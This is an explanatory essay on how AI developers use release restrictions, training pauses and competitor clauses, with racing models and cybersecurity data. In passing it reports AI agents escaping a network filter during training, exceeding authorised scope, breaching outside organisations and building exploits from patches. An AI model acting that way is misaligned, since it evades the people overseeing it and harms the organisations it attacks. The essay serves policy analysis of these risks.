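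An open-weight developer can add a little time by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security firms tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead required organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said at launch that the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests.

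### A period to prepare

The case for using such delays predates the current models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that controls on AI models need to be paired with efforts to make society better able to withstand what the models can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner applies this idea to the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when anyone can get one.

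Toner argues that although the most advanced models are getting more expensive to train, any given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good laptop in a couple of years. Enforcing a permanent ban on a dangerous ability would therefore require increasingly intrusive surveillance. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land fell under suspicion.

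Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, which delays the end of the buffer. They can also test for dangerous abilities early and publish what they find, so that preparation starts sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because the tests gave a clear enough forecast. A company that publishes a worrying result can therefore give others more time to prepare, even if it restricts nothing.

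How much a buffer helps depends on how long preparation takes. Toner's examples for biology include stockpiles of protective equipment, a universal flu vaccine and factories that can expand vaccine production quickly. Some of those would take years, so a restriction lasting four to seven months would cover only the start. Software is a more favourable case because a company can write and distribute a fix in weeks. But Toner warns that operators of critical infrastructure may find it extremely hard to overhaul their security, and that very fast AI progress could make every buffer too short.

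### What defenders finished in seven months

Companies that own their software made good use of the head start. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it got Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Early access explains only part of the increase. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Mozilla's engineers, credits both the models and better techniques for directing them.

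Partners across the programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true total is much higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Finding these flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them.

Some of the repair work didn't need a restricted model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold openly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers already had much of what Anthropic was withholding.

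The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead is stronger for building attacks than for finding flaws. In one Anthropic test, it turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) notes that the test ran without some of Firefox's protections and that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it. Even so, the restriction probably kept a real advantage from attackers, while defenders could have found many of the same flaws with ordinary models.

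Patching was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and which many companies build into their own products. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent, that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and that the volunteers were already overloaded.

The first of those explanations should have weakened over time, but the pace of fixes fell. The security vendor VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models found, and the table shows how the ledger changed over eight weeks.

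| Entries in Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates of other reports | 2 | over 1,600 |

Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in that time and recorded 15 more fixes. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the result looks like a "staggering failure".

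The ledger probably misses many fixes, since VulnCheck itself counted 442 published vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic. The share of fixes is also low partly because most of the findings are candidates still waiting in Anthropic's queue, which no maintainer has seen. But even 442 is only about 1.2% of the total, and a flaw waiting in a queue is as dangerous as one nobody has found. The duplicates show that other people found some of the same flaws, so an attacker could too.

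Many of the findings may also matter less than they first appeared to. Outside reviewers confirmed about 91% of the 1,900 candidates they had checked by May, but Anthropic probably didn't send them a random sample. Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, and only one kept that rating after independent review. When Anthropic began reporting straight to maintainers who had opted in, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports.

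Too few people can check reports and write repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from getting about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. The founder of Linux called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

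Governments and companies have tried to add capacity. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* describes at least five more initiatives that IBM, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and others announced within two months. The earliest of these efforts began in May, a month after the restriction, so defenders spent part of the head start getting organised. The programmes could already be running when the next model is restricted, a lasting benefit that a count of fixes doesn't include.

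### Fixes can help attackers

A published fix shows attackers which code was faulty, so they can work out the flaw and attack people who haven't installed the update. For this reason, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix.

Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to require rare expertise, and AI has made it much easier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, each of which gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly sold models could build some such attacks too, after the researchers switched off the safeguards.

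Attackers no longer need a restricted model to build attacks from software fixes. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had built one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were visible in the code but hadn't reached users. A programme that finds flaws faster therefore also gives attackers more fixes to work from, which makes slow updates more dangerous. Anthropic advises shortening the time between writing a fix and installing it.

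That is easier for a browser that updates itself than for an organisation that must test every change. Papadatos, whose analysis of the EU's Code came up earlier, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The head of Hugging Face takes the opposite view of open models in the same article, arguing that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

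So far there is little sign that the fixes have set off a wave of attacks. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. Users may have updated in time, or most of the flaws may never have been much use to attackers. The second explanation would also make the head start less valuable.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work to regain control after their own AI agents misbehaved. Giving the rest of the world time to prepare was not their main aim.

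OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack covered reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release. The company's post *Path to Astra* says it held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Reuters reported that the company also stopped internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

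OpenAI paused again within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters.

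The second incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The controls it added in August evidently didn't stop an agent from reaching the outside world, so the extra time had improved safety less than OpenAI needed. It may still have helped, because OpenAI noticed the September escape and stopped the run.

Anthropic's first pause also came after a containment failure. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August it said it had halted hacking tests by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. Its November delay of at least six weeks was more unusual, because Anthropic stopped before the new model existed.

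Outsiders can't easily tell whether rivals slowed down in response. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he used the delay to suggest that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause, but a launch follows training that finished earlier, so it is little evidence of whether a company has since changed its pace. Anthropic's November delay could count as a rival slowing after OpenAI, though Anthropic had had accidents of its own.

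These pauses are valuable regardless of what rivals did, because better containment, like other safeguards against loss of control, keeps most of its value even when only one company adopts it. Delaying the whole field is an extra benefit, and it depends on the company's lead. Toner acknowledges that her buffers don't help much here. People have long adapted to criminals' use of tools but have very little experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

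### Spending a lead now or later

A pause uses up lead time that the company might need later. If a company is three months ahead, a two-week pause uses up about 15% of its lead and a six-week pause almost half. The next models will probably be more dangerous, so a week of caution may be worth more then than now.

But a company may lose its saved lead if a rival catches up through better methods, more computing power or theft. Suppose a week's delay would prevent one unit of harm if used today and three if used a year from now. Saving the week is better only if the company has more than a one-in-three chance of still being ahead then. If the chance is 25%, saving the week prevents 0.75 units on average, so the company should pause now. If the chance is 50%, saving it prevents 1.5 units on average, so the company should wait.

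The calculation leaves out what a company learns by pausing. Security repairs carry over to later models, and a developer that has stopped a large training run once knows what breaks and how long a restart takes. OpenAI's first pause also showed that two weeks was too short, which would have been worse to discover with a more capable model. Pausing early makes most sense when the work done during the pause will stay useful, as better containment probably will, and least sense when the company has no particular repair to make.

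Restricting a finished model uses up much less of a lead. The developer gives up sales, but it can keep training models and use the restricted one itself. While Mythos Preview was available only to partners, Anthropic continued to sell other new models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But a restriction does nothing about what the model might do inside the company that built it. If an agent escapes during training, as in OpenAI's September incident, limiting the list of customers comes too late.

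## The objection that restraint hands the lead to less careful rivals

A company that gives up its lead to adopt a safeguard may let a less careful rival take it. This is the most serious argument against acting alone, and the company best known for promising to act alone changed its mind because of it.

Anthropic's original safety framework committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for abandoning that approach. Anthropic argues that the risk from all developers together is what matters to society. If one developer stopped to install protections while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the more careful companies could no longer carry out useful research on safety.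 Anthropic therefore separates the measures it will take regardless of rivals from those it recommends to the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated the remark and reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

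Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its promise because of that forecast, not because a rival had overtaken it during a pause. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports the change alongside a pressure campaign that the Pentagon was running against the company at the time, but the timing doesn't show that the Pentagon influenced the policy.

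Other people make the same argument about countries. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on AI safety seemed "fanciful" to him. He thought that if the American and Chinese governments took advanced AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see how much they could lose by coming second.

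The objection has four premises:

1. Rivals won't slow down when one company does.
2. The safeguard costs the company speed or sales.
3. A place at the front lets a careful company do safety research and influence others.
4. Whoever takes its place would be less careful.

A company that adopts a safeguard keeps its lead if rivals slow down too or if the safeguard barely hinders it. If it does lose the lead, the public is worse off only if the company was doing some good by leading or if the new leader is more dangerous.

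### Racing at an expected loss

Few cases show what rivals do when one company holds back. OpenAI went ahead with its own chatbot after Anthropic withheld its first one in 2022, and outsiders can't tell whether the pauses of 2026 slowed anyone else. Economists have instead tried to predict how rivals would respond from the companies' incentives.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, and safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected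 value for them.

In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win.

In an invented example with two companies, winning is worth 100 to a company, and each company loses 200 in a catastrophe. If one company races, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If both race, it is 40%, and each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The table gives one company's expected payoff.

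| | Rival stays out | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays out | 0 | −60 |
| Company races | 10 | −50 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is better off racing. Both therefore race and expect to lose 50 each, although both would have broken even if neither had raced.

The result depends on how much danger a company adds by joining the race. In the table, a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 40% chance and two create a 70% chance. A company whose rival is racing then expects to lose 80 by staying out and 125 by joining. It would also expect to lose 20 by racing alone, so it does better by staying out whatever the rival does. A company is therefore least likely to follow a rival's restraint when it believes that its own models add little to a danger that others are creating anyway.

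*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that greater danger, instead of deterring the race, widens what it calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy a technology even though its expected value is negative. When deciding whether to deploy, a rational company ignores any loss that it would suffer equally if its rival deployed first, however large.

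### One restrained company in Gan's model

Gan's model estimates the effect of one company's restraint. In the model, an 18-month race would take 69 months under a common rule. Three companies share the risk of catastrophe but compete for one commercial prize. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable throughout the takeoff, and uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise each company keeps a certain value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

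Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which determines the probability of catastrophe:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A racing company accepts another month only if the same delay by all three companies would cut H by at least

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a company values a payoff that comes a month later. The term κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at 50%, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

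The 0.75% is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The other 7.5% arises because a month's delay improves the rivals' chances. Under a rule that binds all three companies, none gains a lead and the group counts all of the danger, so the hurdle is the discount rate of 0.25%.

The probability of catastrophe in Gan's race is 75%. A month's delay would meet the racing company's threshold if it lowered that probability to about 73%. Under the common rule, lowering it to 74.94% would be enough.

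The next table shows what happens when one company restrains itself and the other two then choose the pace that suits each best. All three start with half of their computing power in research.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' share in response | Risk if one company is restrained | Risk if all three are restrained | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
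| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the restrained company's own models, because each company accounts for a third of the industry's hazard. If one company cut its research to 0.06% and its rivals stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 61% under Gan's formula. The rivals' partial slowdown lowers the risk further, to 57%.

Restraint by one company never makes the world more dangerous in this model. Even if both rivals responded by raising their research share to 95%, the most the model allows, the risk would be about 68%, still below 75%. But restraint greatly reduces the company's own chance of winning the prize. At a research share of 0.06%, it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance would fall from 33% to about 1%. At 10%, it would finish about ten months behind, with a chance of roughly 20%.

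Rivals may also speed up in response. Near the starting point, they slow down after a small act of restraint if

prize ÷ value each company keeps anyway > N × (N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. When one company slows, each rival becomes more likely to win. A rival that expects to win more has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But with more than two companies it has also moved closer to even odds, where an extra month's lead makes the most difference, which is a reason for speed. The larger the prize, the more the reason for caution counts.

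With two companies the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With four it is eight. With Gan's three companies it is three, exactly on the boundary, so the rivals ignore a small act of restraint and slow only after a large one.

The 75% figure comes from the borrowed scenario. If full-speed development instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle is 1.7%, which is about seven times the common rule's hurdle rather than 33 times. Gan also didn't observe how strongly companies respond to the prize. He assumed that they put half of their computing power into research and chose κ to match. If κ is half that value, they put only 8% into research and the risk is 49%.

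The model leaves out most of the ways a unilateral safeguard could influence others. Companies don't share what they learn about safety, rivals don't copy a protection because it has proved cheap, and there are no regulators or changing expectations. The 27% to 30% covers only the company's own danger and its rivals' commercial response. Gan's three companies are also equally careful, so the model can't show what the public would lose if the most careful one dropped out.

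### When rivals might follow

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. According to the University of Chicago, if one company can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down, which could leave every participant better off. The paper's abstract is more guarded, and lists commitment devices among several policies that improve welfare "in some environments".

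Whether one company's restraint leads rivals to slow down depends largely on whether they believe its commitment. Anthropic's promise to pause was a poor test of this because it contained an escape clause from the start, and the company could rewrite the policy whenever it chose. A rival that expected Anthropic to give way under pressure had no reason to slow down. Accepting the objection makes a commitment even harder to believe, since a company that says it will keep going as long as others do has told them its restraint won't last. Outside evaluators with the power to report a broken promise would make a commitment more believable, though they couldn't stop a company from openly changing its policy.

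Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show how restraint could last without a binding rule. In their model, two firms can each change speed at any moment and see what the other has done. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither controls. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the most capable AI model exceeds what safety knowledge can handle.

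Suppose that two level firms would each see profits grow by 10% a year if both raced, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as they could. If they kept pace with it instead, their profits would grow by 5% a year without danger. Pacing is then worth more to both of them if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. In general, pacing pays if

yearly risk of disaster when racing > (1 − g) × yearly growth in profits when both race

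where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

Racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern neither firm would want to depart from, when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when the risk is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

The leader does lose its lead in the pacing equilibrium. It races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then stops, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The follower then stops too, unless both firms are already so far beyond the safe level that waiting is no longer worthwhile. It stops because it does not want to destroy its own profits and knows that the leader would start racing again if the follower pulled ahead. Anthropic, by contrast, fears that the rival would catch up and keep going.

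The companies in Gan's model can't sustain a shared slowdown because they each choose one pace for the whole takeoff and can't punish a rival that cheats. If they all pledged to go slowly, each would gain by speeding up, so the pledge would collapse. Real companies can respond to each other, sometimes within a day, as Sam Altman did when Amodei promised to admit evaluators. But there are more than two of them, and they can't see each other's training runs.

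Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden until they release a model. A firm can then build up a lead before its rival notices, and the longer the rival takes to notice, the more tempting it is to cheat. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Evaluators inside the companies could help rivals notice sooner if they are free to publish what they see about capabilities as well as safety. The summaries of internal use that large developers must send to California could also help, if rivals could see them.

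### Players who fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. In each round, paired players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

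The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players, and the clearest was that players copied each other. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were almost twice as high, at the baseline values of the main models.

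The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe seemed, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

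If companies behaved like these players, some rivals would respond to restraint by becoming more careful, because a Safe choice by one player made the other more likely to switch to Safe. But a company that paused and fell behind might be tempted to cut corners to catch up, which isn't part of the objection. The experiment is a loose analogy, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit those who had been careful.

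### What a safeguard costs in speed and sales

Gan's equations can also be used to estimate roughly how much a filter would delay a company. The companies in his model use 45% of their computing power to serve customers. Suppose one of them took all the computing power for its filter from research. If the filter increased the computing power needed to serve customers by about 24%, as Anthropic's first version did, the company would finish the 18-month takeoff about six weeks late. If the increase were 1%, as with the newer version, the company would finish a day or two late. A company could also avoid the delay by charging customers a little more.

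A company that halved its research share for the whole takeoff would still finish in about 22 months instead of 18, because the industry's stock of chips keeps growing and a slower company reaches each stage with more of them. This assumes the company can keep buying chips as fast as before, which may not be true if investors lose interest in a company that is falling behind.

A pause is different because it can stop research altogether and last longer than the company's lead. A pause of a few weeks may fit within that lead, but a company that stops until its security can withstand the most capable governments, which might take years, will fall far behind. The objection therefore applies mainly to long or open-ended pauses. Anthropic's old promise would have required such a pause if its models had become dangerous before its protections were ready.

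Anthropic's revenue has risen sharply since it switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the filters at least didn't cripple its business. But demand for AI was rising quickly, and Anthropic might have grown faster without them. OpenAI had introduced similar screening a month earlier, so Anthropic's main competitor faced a similar burden. Sales to biologists would be a better measure of the filters' effect, since the filters block their requests most often.

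### What a place at the front is worth

A company needs a highly capable model to study how such models misbehave, and a leading company has influence that a struggling one lacks. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a defence official told Axios that the government was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". A company with a weaker product would have found it much harder to refuse the government.

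A proposal to slow down is also more persuasive when it comes from the leading company, because a company that is behind has an obvious reason to want the race stopped. If a careful company's research speeds up safety work for everyone, it makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, faster safety progress lowers the level of risk at which pacing becomes worthwhile. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

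*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing helps safety research. Much of that research measures how dangerous models are so that developers can stop in time. The measurements lose much of their value if competition prevents developers from stopping. Racing also leaves less time to use AI systems of any given ability for safety research before more dangerous ones replace them. A company that races to keep its safety team at the frontier may leave that team too little time to do anything useful.

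Gan finds that racing companies also offset part of any improvement in safety by speeding up. If every company's safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But the companies would respond by putting 61% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk would be 66%. In his examples, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. A careful company could reasonably count some of the remaining gain in favour of staying in the race.

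However, joining the race can make it more dangerous. In Gan's model, two companies put 11% of their computing power into research, take about 28 months, and run a 53% risk. With three companies the risk is 75%, and with four it is 81%. A third company that enters because it cares about safety, but then races like the other two, therefore adds 22 percentage points. Gan keeps the total danger of any given pace the same as he adds companies, so these increases come entirely from competition. If each company instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, the risk still rises with every new entrant he considers.

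Anthropic can reply that the other companies would have raced anyway, and that its example and research have changed how they behave. Some evidence supports this, including OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators. But OpenAI was also Anthropic's closest competitor, and any pressure Anthropic put on its safety practices came with pressure to release sooner. The University of Chicago describes how a government-backed entrant designed to put safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious. A private company would struggle to do this because its investors expect it to keep up with competitors.

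A company doesn't need to be first to do most of its safety work. Anthropic could study misbehaviour in a model two months behind the best one, and regulators would still listen to the company. It would lose much more if it fell so far behind that its models no longer showed the dangerous behaviour its researchers want to study. The value of being at the front is therefore a better argument against a pause of several years than against one of several weeks.

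### Who would take the lead

A less careful rival is building a dangerous model whether or not a more careful company pauses. The pause makes that model more dangerous only if the rival speeds up as a result, for instance because investors and researchers move to it. Misuse is a more serious concern, since customers and attackers who switch to the rival will be using a less protected product.

The size of the harm depends on which rival gains. In the jailbreak tests of July 2026, the two best protected models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so if Anthropic lost a few weeks, the rival most likely to gain would be a company whose filters were about as strong as its own. The comparison could differ for other dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, although Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for a long time,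 the lead might pass to xAI or Google, whose models were much easier to jailbreak, and the premise that restraint helps less careful rivals would be better supported.

The argument about China applies more to a national halt than to a decision by one company. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading American ones by four to seven months on most measures. If one American company paused for six weeks, other American companies would still be ahead. If all the American companies halted for longer than the gap, a Chinese developer could take the lead, unless China slowed down too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries, in which case China could have its own reasons to stop. Each government would need some way to see what the other was doing.

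A company that keeps up with a reckless rival by skipping the same precautions has become reckless itself, and its lead no longer protects anyone. Engadget reported that Chris Painter, METR's director, called Anthropic's decision understandable but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed limit, each small concession can look reasonable compared with the last.

### The company as judge of its own case

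Anthropic profits from accepting the objection. If it decides that pausing would help reckless rivals, it can keep training and selling models and still see itself as the responsible company. OpenAI, Google and xAI could reason the same way, since each can name a competitor it trusts less. If every company sincerely accepts the objection, none of them slows down.

Having a motive to accept an argument doesn't make it wrong, and Anthropic has some safeguards against fooling itself. If it concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because rivals would create the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison of its abilities and protections with those of its competitors. It must also explain what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the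 company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, though Anthropic says it aims to seek reviews more often.

Judging by its conduct since February, the company doesn't believe that every pause gives the lead to a less careful rival. Its policy says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the policy doesn't list, and in November it delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But six weeks is far less than its old promise could have required.

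A company that sincerely believes the objection has a strong reason to want a rule that binds everyone, because such a rule removes the problem. Anthropic says its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether that case was good enough. Supporting a rule doesn't prove public spirit, though. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may favour common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace, a motive compatible with the public interest. Other critics suspect that rules would mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors, which is a reason to look closely at who a proposed rule would burden.

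Companies could also make the objection easier to check by recording, before deciding against a pause, which rival they expected to take the lead, how soon, and with what protections. A company that had to keep the names private could give the record to evaluators, who could compare the forecast with what the rival had released within a year or so.

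## Which safeguards to keep alone and which to tie to rivals' conduct

Some companies have already written down, but only in general terms, how a rival's conduct may change their own safeguards. Most of these competitor clauses let a company reduce its safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic's current clauses instead require it to do more when its rivals are careful or far behind.

### What the clauses allow

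Anthropic's 2023 framework let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself much broader permission to lower its safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, it could do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government to act.

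OpenAI's rule of April 2025 had more conditions. The company first had to confirm rigorously that a rival had a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could then lower its own requirements in that area if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It had to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it was. This rule may no longer apply in the same form. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and it published a new one in November.

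Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in the September 2025 version, which still describes certain measures as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them. The new version also allows the company to adjust its recommended security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

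Meta, Microsoft and Amazon define danger partly by comparing a model with what else is available. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon measure what a model adds to the tools already available, which can include other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore lower both their estimate of the danger and the level of protection they think necessary, without anyone invoking a special clause.

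Anthropic replaced its permission with three commitments in February 2026. The table compares them with the earlier clauses.

| Clause | Trigger | What the company may or must do | Who can check the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | Governments, which Anthropic would consult |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | May lower its safeguards | Mainly Anthropic |
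| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's | OpenAI, which must publish supporting information |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models have similar abilities and weaker security | May lower its security | Outsiders can test the models' abilities but not their developers' security |
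| Anthropic, 2026, when it leads | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Must delay until it has a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead | Someone with inside knowledge of Anthropic and its rivals |
| Anthropic, 2026, when rivals are careful | Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Must match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary | Depends on what rivals disclose |
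| Anthropic, 2026, when a rival has a better measure | The measure is significantly more effective, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Depends on what rivals disclose |

Anthropic has updated its policy twice since the April 2026 version that contains this wording, and the latest update took effect in May. Anthropic mentions no change to the competitor commitments in its summaries of those updates.

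### Who can tell whether a clause applies

A company that wants to lower its protection has to judge a rival's safeguards as well as the rival's capabilities, and it can easily underrate the safeguards. Rivals keep some measures secret, and others, such as changes to training, may not be visible in the finished model. Two companies can also get the same protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues note that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Outside jailbreak tests have made filters easier to assess, but nobody outside a company can similarly test how well it guards its model weights.

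Anthropic's 2026 commitments depend on information that is even harder to get. The company concedes that it often won't know whether one of the scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgement. It gave an example of this difficulty in November 2026.

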